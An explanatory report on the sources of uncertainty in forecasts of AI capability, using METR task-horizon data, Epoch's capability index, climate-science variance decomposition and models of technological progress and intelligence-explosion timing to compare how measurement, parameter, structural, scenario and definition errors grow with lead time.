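# Sources of uncertainty in AI forecasts, from months to decades ahead

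## What can make a forecast of AI wrong

AI forecasters try to estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at a future date, how widely people will use them, and what will change as a result. They extend past trends, model the inputs to progress (computing power, data and better algorithms), survey researchers, run prediction markets and write scenarios. Governments and companies use the forecasts to plan laws, data centres and budgets, often years before anyone can check whether the forecasts were right.

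Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. They consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 stalls, slows, keeps its recent pace or accelerates dramatically, and they find little agreement among experts on which is most likely. In the slowest scenario, AI systems in 2030 still need people to prompt them in detail and check their work, while in the fastest they match or surpass humans at cognitive tasks.

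Some of this spread comes from lead time, which is how far ahead a forecast reaches. Near-term forecasts look up to one year ahead, medium-term forecasts one to five years, and long-term forecasts more than five. These boundaries are a convention, but they matter because an error that is barely noticeable after one year can outweigh all other errors after ten.

### Measures of capability

The simplest measure is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of problems that a system solves. Scores are easy to compare, but they cannot exceed 100%, so a rising trend must flatten near the top even if the underlying ability keeps improving.

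The task horizon avoids that ceiling. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system about six times on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the chance of success for any task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system works, and it does not mean that the system can do everything a person does in two hours.

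Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale so that old and new models can be ranked together. The scale has no natural unit. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested.

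### One question at three lead times

How long a software task will the best AI system complete, half the time, in one, three and ten years? METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who relays an account in The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles every 3.6 months. These are second-hand figures, but they are good enough to start from. If the trend simply continues, the horizon H after t months is

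H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is today's horizon (40 hours) and d is the doubling time (3.6 months). The table gives the answer on that assumption and then changes one thing at a time. A working week has 40 hours and a working year 2,000.

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours today, doubling every 3.6 months | 10 weeks | 20 years | 216 million years |
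| Today's value is anywhere from 17 to 220 hours | 4 to 55 weeks | 9 to 113 years | 90 million to 1.2 billion years |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3 weeks | 35 weeks | 2,900 years |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 8 weeks | 3 years | 860 years |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 14 weeks | infinite | infinite |

The last column is not a realistic prediction, because no task takes a person 216 million years. Well before task lengths reach that figure, either the trend will break or the measure will stop being meaningful.

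The second row of the table shows measurement error, the gap between a system's score and the ability it is meant to measure. Its range uses the relative error from an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR put that model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 hours to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR has since added much longer tasks, so the interval around Astra may be narrower (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results as evidence that the relevant abilities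 are also getting harder to measure.

Measurement error can be systematic as well as random, and repeating a test does not reduce systematic error. METR's main suite consists of self-contained tasks that a computer can score, but much real work is not self-contained and cannot be scored that way. Naam estimates from company data that the 80% horizon on actual research work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider may do the same task up to ten times faster. After a tenfold allowance for this, the projections are still three to four times longer.

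Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the value of a quantity in a model that one otherwise accepts, in this case the doubling time. Bengio and colleagues used seven months in February 2026, and METR's later figure is about half that. Estimates of the current pace on the ECI are closer together but still differ. OpenAI measures 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, compared with Epoch's 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By Naam's rule of thumb, those rates imply doubling times of about 3.7 and 4.3 months. Some inputs to progress are even less certain. Studies of algorithmic efficiency, the rate at which developers learn to get the same performance from less computing power, suggest a gain of about 3 times a year, but Bengio and colleagues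 note that the data cannot rule out anything from 2 to 6. Over five years, a yearly gain of 2 times compounds to 32-fold, and a yearly gain of 6 times compounds to 7,776-fold.

Structural uncertainty is more fundamental because it concerns which model is right. The last two rows of the table start from the same horizon and doubling time as the first. After a year they give 8 and 14 weeks, close enough for measurement noise to hide the difference. After three years, one gives three working years and the other has reached infinity. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). That is good evidence about the period it covers, but it cannot settle whether AI systems will now speed up the research that produces their successors.

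There are signs that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that it attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. If the attribution is right, d in the formula now shrinks as H grows, and a forecaster needs a different equation. Parameter and structural uncertainty together make up scientific uncertainty.

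None of the rows covers scenario uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what people will decide, such as how much to invest, how to regulate AI, whether to pause development and whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues judge that neither chip production nor energy is likely to stop the growth of training compute (the computing power used to build a model) before 2030, provided that investment continues. Whether it will continue is unknown, and they call this a major reason for uncertainty about the coming years. The amounts involved are large. The biggest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing alone, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. Many forecasts simply assume that investment will continue. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) state in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of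 the field for the research organisation RAND, that their analysis largely assumes that current investment and improvement persist. A forecast built on such an assumption is a conditional forecast, and it can be wrong if the assumption fails, even when its reasoning is sound.

Forecasts also vary because people word or understand the forecast event differently, which is called definition uncertainty. "Complete" could mean succeeding half the time or four times in five. In 2025, the first standard gave a horizon of 2.5 hours and the second gave 20 to 30 minutes. "The best system" may or may not include models that a company has built but not released. "Task" also needs defining. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. These problems get worse as tasks get longer. In a January note, METR (2026) called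 speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", since nobody has defined precisely which population of tasks its suite represents, and reasonable people could extrapolate it to quite different trends. The suite's tasks are self-contained, for instance, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. This may be the most serious problem for ten-year forecasts, and better data on today's models would not solve it.

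### From what systems can do to what society experiences

The question about software tasks concerns ability only. A minister who wants to know about jobs is asking about something else. Sarma and colleagues separate three targets that forecasts often run together:

- capability existence, the first time that a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it;
- operational deployment, when widely used products and workflows include that ability;
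- the onset of societal transformation, when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable at significant scale.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

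Diffusion uncertainty is uncertainty about how fast a given capability will spread, and with what result. Past technologies have varied widely in this. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Within AI, according to Bengio and colleagues, coding assistants became widespread among software developers one to four years after release. Medical systems that diagnose as well as doctors in research settings often need a further three to five years for approval, integration and training. Progress can also be uneven within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Nobody could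 have predicted from a single figure for capability which part of the work would change first.

The choice of target can affect a forecast more than any other choice the forecaster makes. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues observe that full automation requires deployment as well as ability. Some of the 69-year gap therefore reflects uncertainty about how quickly AI will be adopted, but its size suggests that the wording of the questions also contributed substantially.

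### Chance, ignorance and choice

Statisticians have an older way of dividing uncertainty. They call uncertainty that comes from chance "aleatory", after the Latin word for a die, and uncertainty that comes from ignorance "epistemic". Study reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty, such as how a fair die will land.

In AI, uncertainty from chance is easy to confuse with uncertainty from ignorance. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. METR looked at its results on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Chance plays a part in the mixed group. For the other tasks, the 50% figure reflects our ignorance of which kind a given task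 is, and a better theory of what makes tasks hard for AI would reduce that ignorance.

Research can reduce most measurement error, though this can take a lot of work. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty. Researchers can also check a measurement by repeating it with a different test. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new suite in January, most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. Parameter uncertainty also shrinks with more data, since each new model adds a point to the trend.

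Structural uncertainty also comes from a lack of knowledge, but it takes longer to reduce. The early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, and METR warns that fitting a logistic curve before growth has slowed can produce wildly different ceilings from small differences in the data. The data needed to distinguish the two models may not be available until growth slows.

Scenario uncertainty is not clearly a matter of either chance or missing knowledge, because it depends on decisions that people have not yet made. Forecasters can study how governments and companies usually behave, but the decision-makers can also determine the outcome themselves, and a published forecast may influence them. The sensible response is to make separate conditional forecasts, such as one if investment continues and one if it halves. Diffusion uncertainty combines ignorance about how organisations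 adapt with choices that they have still to make. Definition uncertainty is the easiest to remove, since it takes only careful wording, though the reworded forecast may describe an event that few people care much about.

### The expected ordering, and what "dominate" means

People often expect measurement noise to dominate near-term forecasts of AI, scientific uncertainty to dominate medium-term ones, and human choices to dominate long-term ones. This expectation comes from a study of climate projections. The reasoning is that an error in the starting point stays proportionally the same, an error in the growth rate compounds, and decisions take years to show their full effect.

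The table only partly supports this hypothesis. Uncertainty about today's value spreads the one-year forecast across a 13-fold range, while using a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 7 changes it about 3-fold. After three years the doubling time matters more, changing the forecast 29-fold. These results depend on the ranges assumed. With a more precise measurement of today's value or a less certain growth rate, the doubling time would become the larger source of uncertainty sooner. The table does not cover choices, and the hypothesis omits uncertainty about diffusion and definitions, which can be larger than any source it includes.

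It also leaves "dominate" undefined. The usual meaning is the largest share of total variance, variance being the standard measure of spread. For the task horizon it is natural to count in doublings, because the formula then becomes a sum:

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d

If the errors in the two terms are independent, their variances add, so each source has a definite share of the total variance. Splitting the total this way is called variance decomposition.

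A planner may care more about which source would move the forecast furthest once resolved, and that can differ from the source that contributes the most variance. Suppose uncertainty about the growth rate gives the three-year forecast of ten doublings a standard deviation of three doublings, which is a variance of 9. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that governments halt all progress tomorrow. A halt would remove all ten doublings, so this possibility contributes a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 10², or 4.75. The growth rate contributes nearly twice as much variance, but learning its true value would typically move the forecast by about three doublings, while news of a halt would move it by more than nine.

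The largest source of uncertainty can also mean the one that explains most of the disagreement between forecasters. Two people who both put the chance of a halt in AI progress at 5% are equally unsure about it, so it explains none of the difference between their forecasts. If they mean different things by AGI, they may each be confident and still give dates decades apart. Sarma and colleagues think that definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement about AGI, but not all of it, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on the terms.

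## How theory says each error grows with lead time

The expected ordering comes from climate science, where researchers can run many models on the same inputs and measure how far the results spread. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, wanted to know how much of the uncertainty in temperature projections further research could remove. They divided it into three sources:

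- internal variability, the natural fluctuation of the climate, which would continue even if greenhouse gases stayed constant;
- model uncertainty, the disagreement between climate models about how much the same emissions will warm the planet;
- scenario uncertainty, which comes from not knowing future emissions.

### How the climate study split the variance

Hawkins and Sutton used 45 projections, from 15 global climate models under three emission scenarios (high, medium and low). They fitted a smooth curve, a fourth-order polynomial, to each projection from 1950 to 2099. They treated the curve as the model's response to emissions and the deviations from it as internal variability.

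Next they weighted the models by how well each reproduced the observed warming up to 2000, which they put at 0.25°C above the 1971–2000 average. A model's weight is 1 divided by the sum of the observed warming and the model's error, so a model that warmed by 0.50°C counts half as much as one that warmed by 0.25°C.

They then calculated three variances. For internal variability, they took the variance of the wiggles, averaged it across models and held it constant over time. For model uncertainty, they took the weighted variance of the 15 curves within each scenario and averaged it across the scenarios. For scenario uncertainty, they averaged the models within each scenario and took the variance of the three averages. They assumed the sources do not interact and added the three variances.

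These steps follow the law of total variance. If Y is the quantity to forecast and S is the scenario, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average spread within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' averages. Applying the law again within each scenario splits the first term into internal variability and differences between models.

In the first decade, internal variability accounted for 40–60% of the total uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty was the largest source almost everywhere, and at high latitudes it made up more than 70% of the variance. By the ninth decade, scenario uncertainty was the largest source over much of the globe, although model uncertainty was still larger at high latitudes. Internal variability stayed the same size, and its share fell only because the other two sources grew. Differences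 in emissions mattered late because the climate responds to emissions slowly. The three scenarios start in 2000 but give nearly identical temperatures until around 2025.

Hawkins and Sutton pointed out that their method measures how far projections differ from one another, not how far they will differ from what happens. This limit applies to any exercise of this kind, since fifteen models can agree and all be wrong.

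### How stable the climate ordering is

Which source of uncertainty is largest at each lead time depends on the quantity being forecast. Hawkins and Sutton (2011), in *The potential to narrow uncertainty in projections of regional precipitation change*, applied a similar analysis to rain and snow. Internal variability was the largest source everywhere in the first decade, and in many regions until the third. After that, model uncertainty was generally the largest. Scenario uncertainty stayed small or negligible at all lead times, except near the poles at the end of the century. For precipitation averaged over the whole planet, model uncertainty was the largest source from the start. Scenario uncertainty never became the largest source, even though future emissions are just as uncertain for precipitation forecasts as for temperature forecasts.

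Lehner, Deser and colleagues, including Hawkins, tested the method in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (2020). They used seven climate models that research centres had run between 16 and 100 times each. Averaging many runs of one model shows its response without a fitted curve. The team then treated the runs of a single model as if they came from different models, so any model uncertainty in the result was false. For global temperature, this false uncertainty peaked at about 10% of the total around 2020 and fell below 5% by 2040. For the British Isles, it peaked at 10% to 50%, depending on the model. It arose because slow natural fluctuations affected the fitted polynomials and so appeared as differences in trend. A forecaster who fits a trend to a handful of AI systems runs the same risk, because a few lucky releases in a row look like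 faster progress.

Comparing two generations of climate models raises a bigger problem. The table gives each source's share of the variance in local temperature, averaged over the globe. The share for internal variability is what remains after subtracting the shares Lehner and colleagues report for the other two.

| Models and source | 2015–2024 | 2045–2054 | 2085–2094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models: internal variability | 55% | 9% | 2% |
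| Older models: model uncertainty | 14% | 26% | 24% |
| Older models: scenario uncertainty | 31% | 65% | 74% |
| Newer models: internal variability | 58% | 9% | 1% |
| Newer models: model uncertainty | 40% | 65% | 45% |
| Newer models: scenario uncertainty | 2% | 26% | 54% |

The newer models reproduce the expected ordering, but in the older ones model uncertainty is not the largest source in any of the three periods. Part of the difference arises because the scenarios branch off after 2005 in the older set and after 2014 in the newer one, and part because some of the new models warm more strongly. Both generations give the expected ordering for global average temperature, which is well studied. For other quantities, a different starting date or a few unusual models can change the ordering.

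The split also depends on the order of the calculation. Models' projections usually differ from each other a little more under high emissions than under low ones, and Hawkins and Sutton's method counts this extra difference as model uncertainty. Lehner and colleagues mention that one could instead measure the spread between scenarios for each model first and then average across models, which would count the same difference as scenario uncertainty.

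Finally, climate scientists do not assign probabilities to emission scenarios, but taking the variance of three scenario averages treats the scenarios as equally likely. This assumption can greatly change how much scenarios contribute to the total variance. Suppose that AI progresses by ten doublings if investment continues (with a standard deviation of three) and by six if investment halves (with a standard deviation of two). Uncertainty about which case will occur contributes 38% of the variance if the two are equally likely, but 14% if continued investment has a 90% chance.

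### How fast each source grows

The same reasoning works without climate models. The earlier formula for the task horizon, counted in doublings, had only a starting value and a rate. With the other sources added, and with y(t) for the base-2 logarithm of any capability measure after t years, it becomes

y(t) = y₀ + g·t + ½·a·t² + shocks + choices

Here y₀ is today's value, g is the rate of progress in doublings a year, and a is the yearly change in that rate. The table again assumes independent errors. In it, σ is the standard deviation of each quantity, and L is the number of years before a decision has any effect.

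| Source of error | Variance after t years | Growth from year 1 to year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of today's value | σ₀² | none |
| Random shocks | σₛ²·t | 10 times |
| Rate of progress | σ_g²·t² | 100 times |
| Change in the rate | ¼·σₐ²·t⁴ | 10,000 times |
| Choices that alter the rate | 0 until year L, then σ_c²·(t − L)² | depends on L |

A mistake about today's value moves the whole forecast up or down by the same number of doublings. Random shocks are events with lasting effects, such as an unusually good or disappointing release. Each year brings a new shock, and the variances of independent shocks add up, so their total variance is proportional to the lead time t. A mistake about the growth rate adds the same error every year, so the error is proportional to t and its variance to t². If the rate is changing by an unknown amount, the yearly mistake gets larger each year, so the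 error is proportional to t² and its variance to t⁴.

An uncertain rate is parameter uncertainty, and an uncertain change in the rate is the simplest form of structural uncertainty. The powers of t guarantee that both will eventually exceed measurement error, however bad the measurement. They do not guarantee that choices come to dominate. A decision that changes the rate of progress produces a variance that grows with the square of time, just as ignorance of the rate does, and it starts later. Choices overtake the rate only if σ_c is larger than σ_g, and this happens at

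t = L·σ_c / (σ_c − σ_g)

If the change in the rate is also uncertain, the variance it contributes grows with the fourth power of lead time and eventually exceeds the other two, unless people's choices also affect that change. The algebra supports the expected shift from noise to scientific uncertainty much better than the later shift to human choices.

The independence assumption is doubtful because the latest measurement is usually also the last point used to fit the trend. An error that makes today's value too high therefore also makes the estimated rate too high. The two errors reinforce each other, so the total variance is larger than the sum in the table.

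### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived and tested a formula of this kind for the cost of technologies ranging from transistors to beer. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year's change is a constant trend plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. A forecaster who knows the last m yearly changes estimates the trend by averaging them. If the shocks have a standard deviation of K, the average has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it t years ahead multiplies that by t². The expected squared error is

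K² × (t + t²/m)

apart from a correction of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which approaches 1 as the record gets longer. The first term comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the trend perfectly. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend. They are equal when t = m, so a poorly known rate overtakes random shocks when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back. With five years of data, the rate accounts for a sixth of the squared error after one year and four-fifths after twenty.

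To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from every possible past date, up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with what followed. They estimated the trend for each forecast from the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with lead time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good years tended to follow good years, so shocks added more to the forecast errors than they would have if they were independent. Allowing for this correlation gave a good fit at all lead times, though Farmer and Lafond chose its strength to match the errors. A lower value that they estimated separately from the cost data did not fit.

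Two results matter for AI. The errors did not visibly grow faster than the formula predicts, so uncertain acceleration did not noticeably add to them within 20 years for these technologies. Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically, and in the fitted relationship a typical yearly shock was about three-quarters of a year's progress.

The sample makes technology look somewhat more predictable than it is, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, that showed no statistically significant improvement across the full record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The sample also consists of cost data. None of the technologies in it did the research that improved them, as AI may now be starting to do.

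### A worked example with METR's figures

METR's January 2026 figures provide the numbers needed for the first and third rows of the table of variances. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The top of that interval is 4.3 times the bottom, or 2.1 doublings. A 95% interval spans about 3.9 standard deviations, so σ₀ is about 0.54 doublings.

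The rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the year the trend is measured from. METR's data gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year. If half the difference between the slowest and fastest rates is one standard deviation, σ_g is about 1.12 doublings a year. The error from the rate, σ_g·t, then exceeds the measurement error, σ₀, after about six months.

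METR's fit to data since 2023 alone gives a narrower interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days. If that is a 95% interval, σ_g is only 0.29 doublings a year, and measurement error remains the larger error for about 22 months. If it is a 90% interval, measurement error remains larger for about a year and a half.

| Lead time | Noise share, fits from different start dates | Noise share, interval of the 2023 fit only |
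|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 98% |
| 1 year | 19% | 77% |
| 2 years | 5% | 46% |
| 5 years | 1% | 12% |

The narrow interval shows how precisely the data determine the rate, assuming it has been constant since 2023 and will stay constant. The wider range also includes uncertainty about which past period is the best guide. It is rough, because the three fits share data and treating half their range as a standard deviation is only a convention. But the later fits are consistently faster, which suggests that the rate has changed before, so a forecaster should probably use something closer to the wider range.

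These figures precede METR's correction of a statistical mistake on 3 March 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 129 days for the corrected fit since 2023, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158. Using that interval moves the later crossing only from 22 months to 21. The wide range is more sensitive to new data. In *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov reported that by 20 February the trend over all years had a doubling time of 183 days, and calculated 100 days for the leading models since 2024. Those two figures would delay the earlier crossing from six months to about eight.

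The crossing also depends on whether the forecast concerns ability or a future score. Someone who predicts METR's next published figure faces measurement error in both today's value and the future one. If both are equally noisy, the crossing under the wide range again moves to about eight months.

The example leaves out random shocks, which could matter a lot. If Farmer and Lafond's relationship between speed and volatility held for AI, a trend of 2.8 doublings a year would come with shocks of about two doublings a year. At one year ahead, these shocks would contribute more variance than measurement and the rate combined, even with the wide range. This extrapolates well beyond their data, since AI's horizon has grown more than twice as fast as the fastest technology in their sample, DNA sequencing. Still, it suggests that much of the near-term uncertainty may come from the irregular timing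 of real advances, and better tests would not reduce that part.

Acceleration changes the result at longer lead times. Suppose σₐ is 1, meaning a forecaster thinks the rate could easily rise or fall each year by one doubling per year. Even with the wide range for the rate, acceleration becomes the largest source of variance after 2.2 years. After ten years it contributes a variance of 2,500, compared with 125 for the rate and 0.3 for measurement.

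The calculation can also include choices by governments and companies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a permanent halt takes effect in one year and stops progress that would otherwise continue at 2.8 doublings a year. The standard deviation of this effect on the rate is 2.8 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or about 1.12, the same as the wide estimate for the rate itself. Because the halt starts a year later, the uncertainty from choices would gradually approach the uncertainty from the rate but never exceed it. With the narrow estimate, it would exceed it after about 16 months. So whether choices dominate depends as much on how well forecasters know the rate as on how unpredictable governments and companies are.

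### Forecasting a date instead of a level

Many AI forecasts give the date of an event, such as the arrival of AGI, and errors in dates behave differently from errors in levels. To reach a target D doublings above today's value at a constant rate g takes

T = D / g

A small error in the measured level of ability, divided by the rate of progress, gives the error in the forecast date. If progress runs at 2.8 doublings a year, measurement noise of 0.54 doublings moves the date by about ten weeks. When progress is fast, even a poor measurement of today's ability shifts the forecast date only slightly.

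A target of 2,000 hours, a working year, is about 8.6 doublings above the January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's three fits reach it after 4.6, 3.1 and 2.1 years. The slowest and fastest fits therefore differ by only two and a half years on the date, although the task lengths they predict for three years out differ by a factor of about 100.

Errors in forecast dates are also lopsided. A rate 1.12 doublings a year below the middle estimate delays the target by two years, while a rate the same amount above it brings the target forward by less than a year. When a forecaster cannot exclude a rate close to zero, some possible dates are extremely far away and the average date can be infinite. The median is more useful in such cases, which is one reason surveys usually report it.

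The contrast is sharpest in models in which AI speeds up AI research, because some of them predict infinite capability at a finite date. Near that date, the variance of the capability level has no meaning, but a forecaster can still ask how uncertain the date is. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates this uncertainty for a simple model of an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI improves itself at an accelerating pace. In the model, new ideas arrive at random moments, and each one multiplies capability, which makes the next idea arrive sooner. If the feedback is strong enough, the waiting times shrink so quickly that infinitely many ideas arrive in a finite time. Li, Gao and colleagues treat this as a property of an idealised equation and say that their numbers are not empirical forecasts.

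In a model where each new idea shortens all later waits by the same factor, the relative uncertainty about the time left before an intelligence explosion never shrinks, even for an observer who knows every parameter. This is because the remaining process is always a faster copy of the whole. Suppose that each idea doubles capability, the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average, and each later one takes about three-quarters as long as the one before. The expected time to the explosion is then 19 months, with a standard deviation of seven months, or 37%. When the expected time left is six months, the standard deviation is still 37%, which is now about two months. The uncertainty in months shrinks, but no faster than the time left to respond. Chance matters less if progress comes in many small steps. If each idea adds 5% to capability, the relative uncertainty is about 10%.

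In the version with doublings, a twelve-month response therefore has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. The example begins at 4.5 months, so a response started then would already be too late to meet that standard.

Uncertainty about the strength of the feedback adds more to forecast error than random timing does. Li and colleagues converted a published 90% interval for the returns to research into a probability distribution, which gave a 74% chance that the feedback is strong enough for an explosion. If it is, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten. The average wait is infinite because the feedback might be only barely strong enough. Random timing alone cannot produce such long waits, so uncertainty about the feedback's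 strength accounts for most of the chance of a very long wait, as expected from the growth formulas.

Structural uncertainty also takes a long time to resolve in this model. Li and colleagues calculated how many ideas an ideal observer must see to distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth, with a 5% chance of error either way. If each idea doubles capability, their limiting formula gives about eight, though it is only approximate for steps this large. By then, only about 12% of the expected time to the explosion remains. Small changes to the model can also change the outcome. If each improvement takes some fixed time to deploy before it can speed up research, capability never becomes infinite, though it still grows faster than any exponential.

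A forecast from 1960 shows the danger of trusting one curve. Li and colleagues recount how three researchers fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The population's growth rate peaked within about a decade of the forecast and has fallen since.

### Where the climate analogy fails

Climate models rest on physical laws that scientists have tested independently, and researchers can check the models against more than a century of temperature records. Hawkins and Sutton could give less weight to a model that reproduced recent warming badly. AI forecasters have no comparable equations and rely on trend lines, growth models borrowed from economics and their own judgement. A survey has applied variance decomposition to AI forecasts, but it decomposes the spread of experts' answers, which may be much narrower or wider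 than the true uncertainty.

Measurement error, the first source of uncertainty in AI forecasts, also differs in kind from internal variability, its counterpart in climate forecasts. Better tests can reduce measurement error because it exists only in the estimate, whereas internal variability is a real fluctuation in temperature that no thermometer can remove. The closest equivalent to internal variability in AI is the irregular arrival of new methods and models, which the usual statement of the ordering leaves out. Temperatures tend to return to normal after a cold year, but the effect of a breakthrough lasts, so it belongs in the table's row for errors that grow with time.

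Climate research centres run their models on a common set of emission scenarios, but AI forecasters have not agreed on which levels of investment, regulation or international cooperation to consider. Two forecasters can therefore apply the mathematics correctly and still disagree about how much these choices matter. The estimated effect will be large if the scenarios include a worldwide ban and very small if they include only slightly different budgets.

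Choices affect AI faster than emissions affect temperature. Oceans take decades to warm, but a company that stops a training run changes its own progress the same day, and a decision not to release a model immediately changes what the public can use. For decisions like these, L is close to zero, so scenario uncertainty can be large even in forecasts for the next few months.

The last difference is that the sources of error in AI forecasts may not be independent. Hawkins and Sutton treated emissions as an input unaffected by what the models project. In AI, people who expect rapid progress may invest more, which speeds it up, or demand restrictions, which would slow it down. Extra investment makes the errors reinforce each other, so the total variance exceeds the sum of the separate variances, while restrictions make the errors partly cancel. Either way, part of the variance comes from science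 and choice jointly, and how much of it a forecaster assigns to each depends on which one the calculation takes first.

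## How accurately present capability is measured

The worked example with METR's figures put the error in today's value at 0.54 doublings for every lead time. That number came from METR's confidence interval, which covers only random variation in which tasks are in the suite and how each attempt turned out. It leaves out errors in the human working times, disputes over what counts as success, the effect of the software around a model, and differences between test tasks and real jobs. METR's intervals also get wider as models approach the hardest tasks in the suite.

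### Sampling

A benchmark is a sample of possible problems. If a system would solve a share p of all problems of some kind, and a test contains n independent ones, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for a test with 500 problems and 7.6 for one with 43. A lead of a point or two on tests of these sizes is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* reports scores of 54.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, a test of whether code is ready to merge, and calls the models equal because the difference is not statistically significant. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

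METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families. Because tasks in the same family resemble each other, METR estimates uncertainty by redrawing families at random, then tasks within families, then attempts, and refitting its curve each time. The resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction, according to METR (2026). *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the suite between one and four hours long, the range that determined the leading models' horizons in 2025.

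Wide intervals do not make comparisons between models equally uncertain. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals of GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially, and concludes that METR's test cannot distinguish two models of obviously different ability. But overlap alone does not show that, because both models attempted the same tasks. As Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explain, tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, and a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon. Suppose each model's error has a part shared with all other models and a part of its own. The average error of N models then has a variance of

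σ²(shared) + σ²(own) / N

If 80% of the variance is shared, averaging ten models removes only 18% of the total. But the shared part cancels in the difference between two models, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any particular model's horizon.

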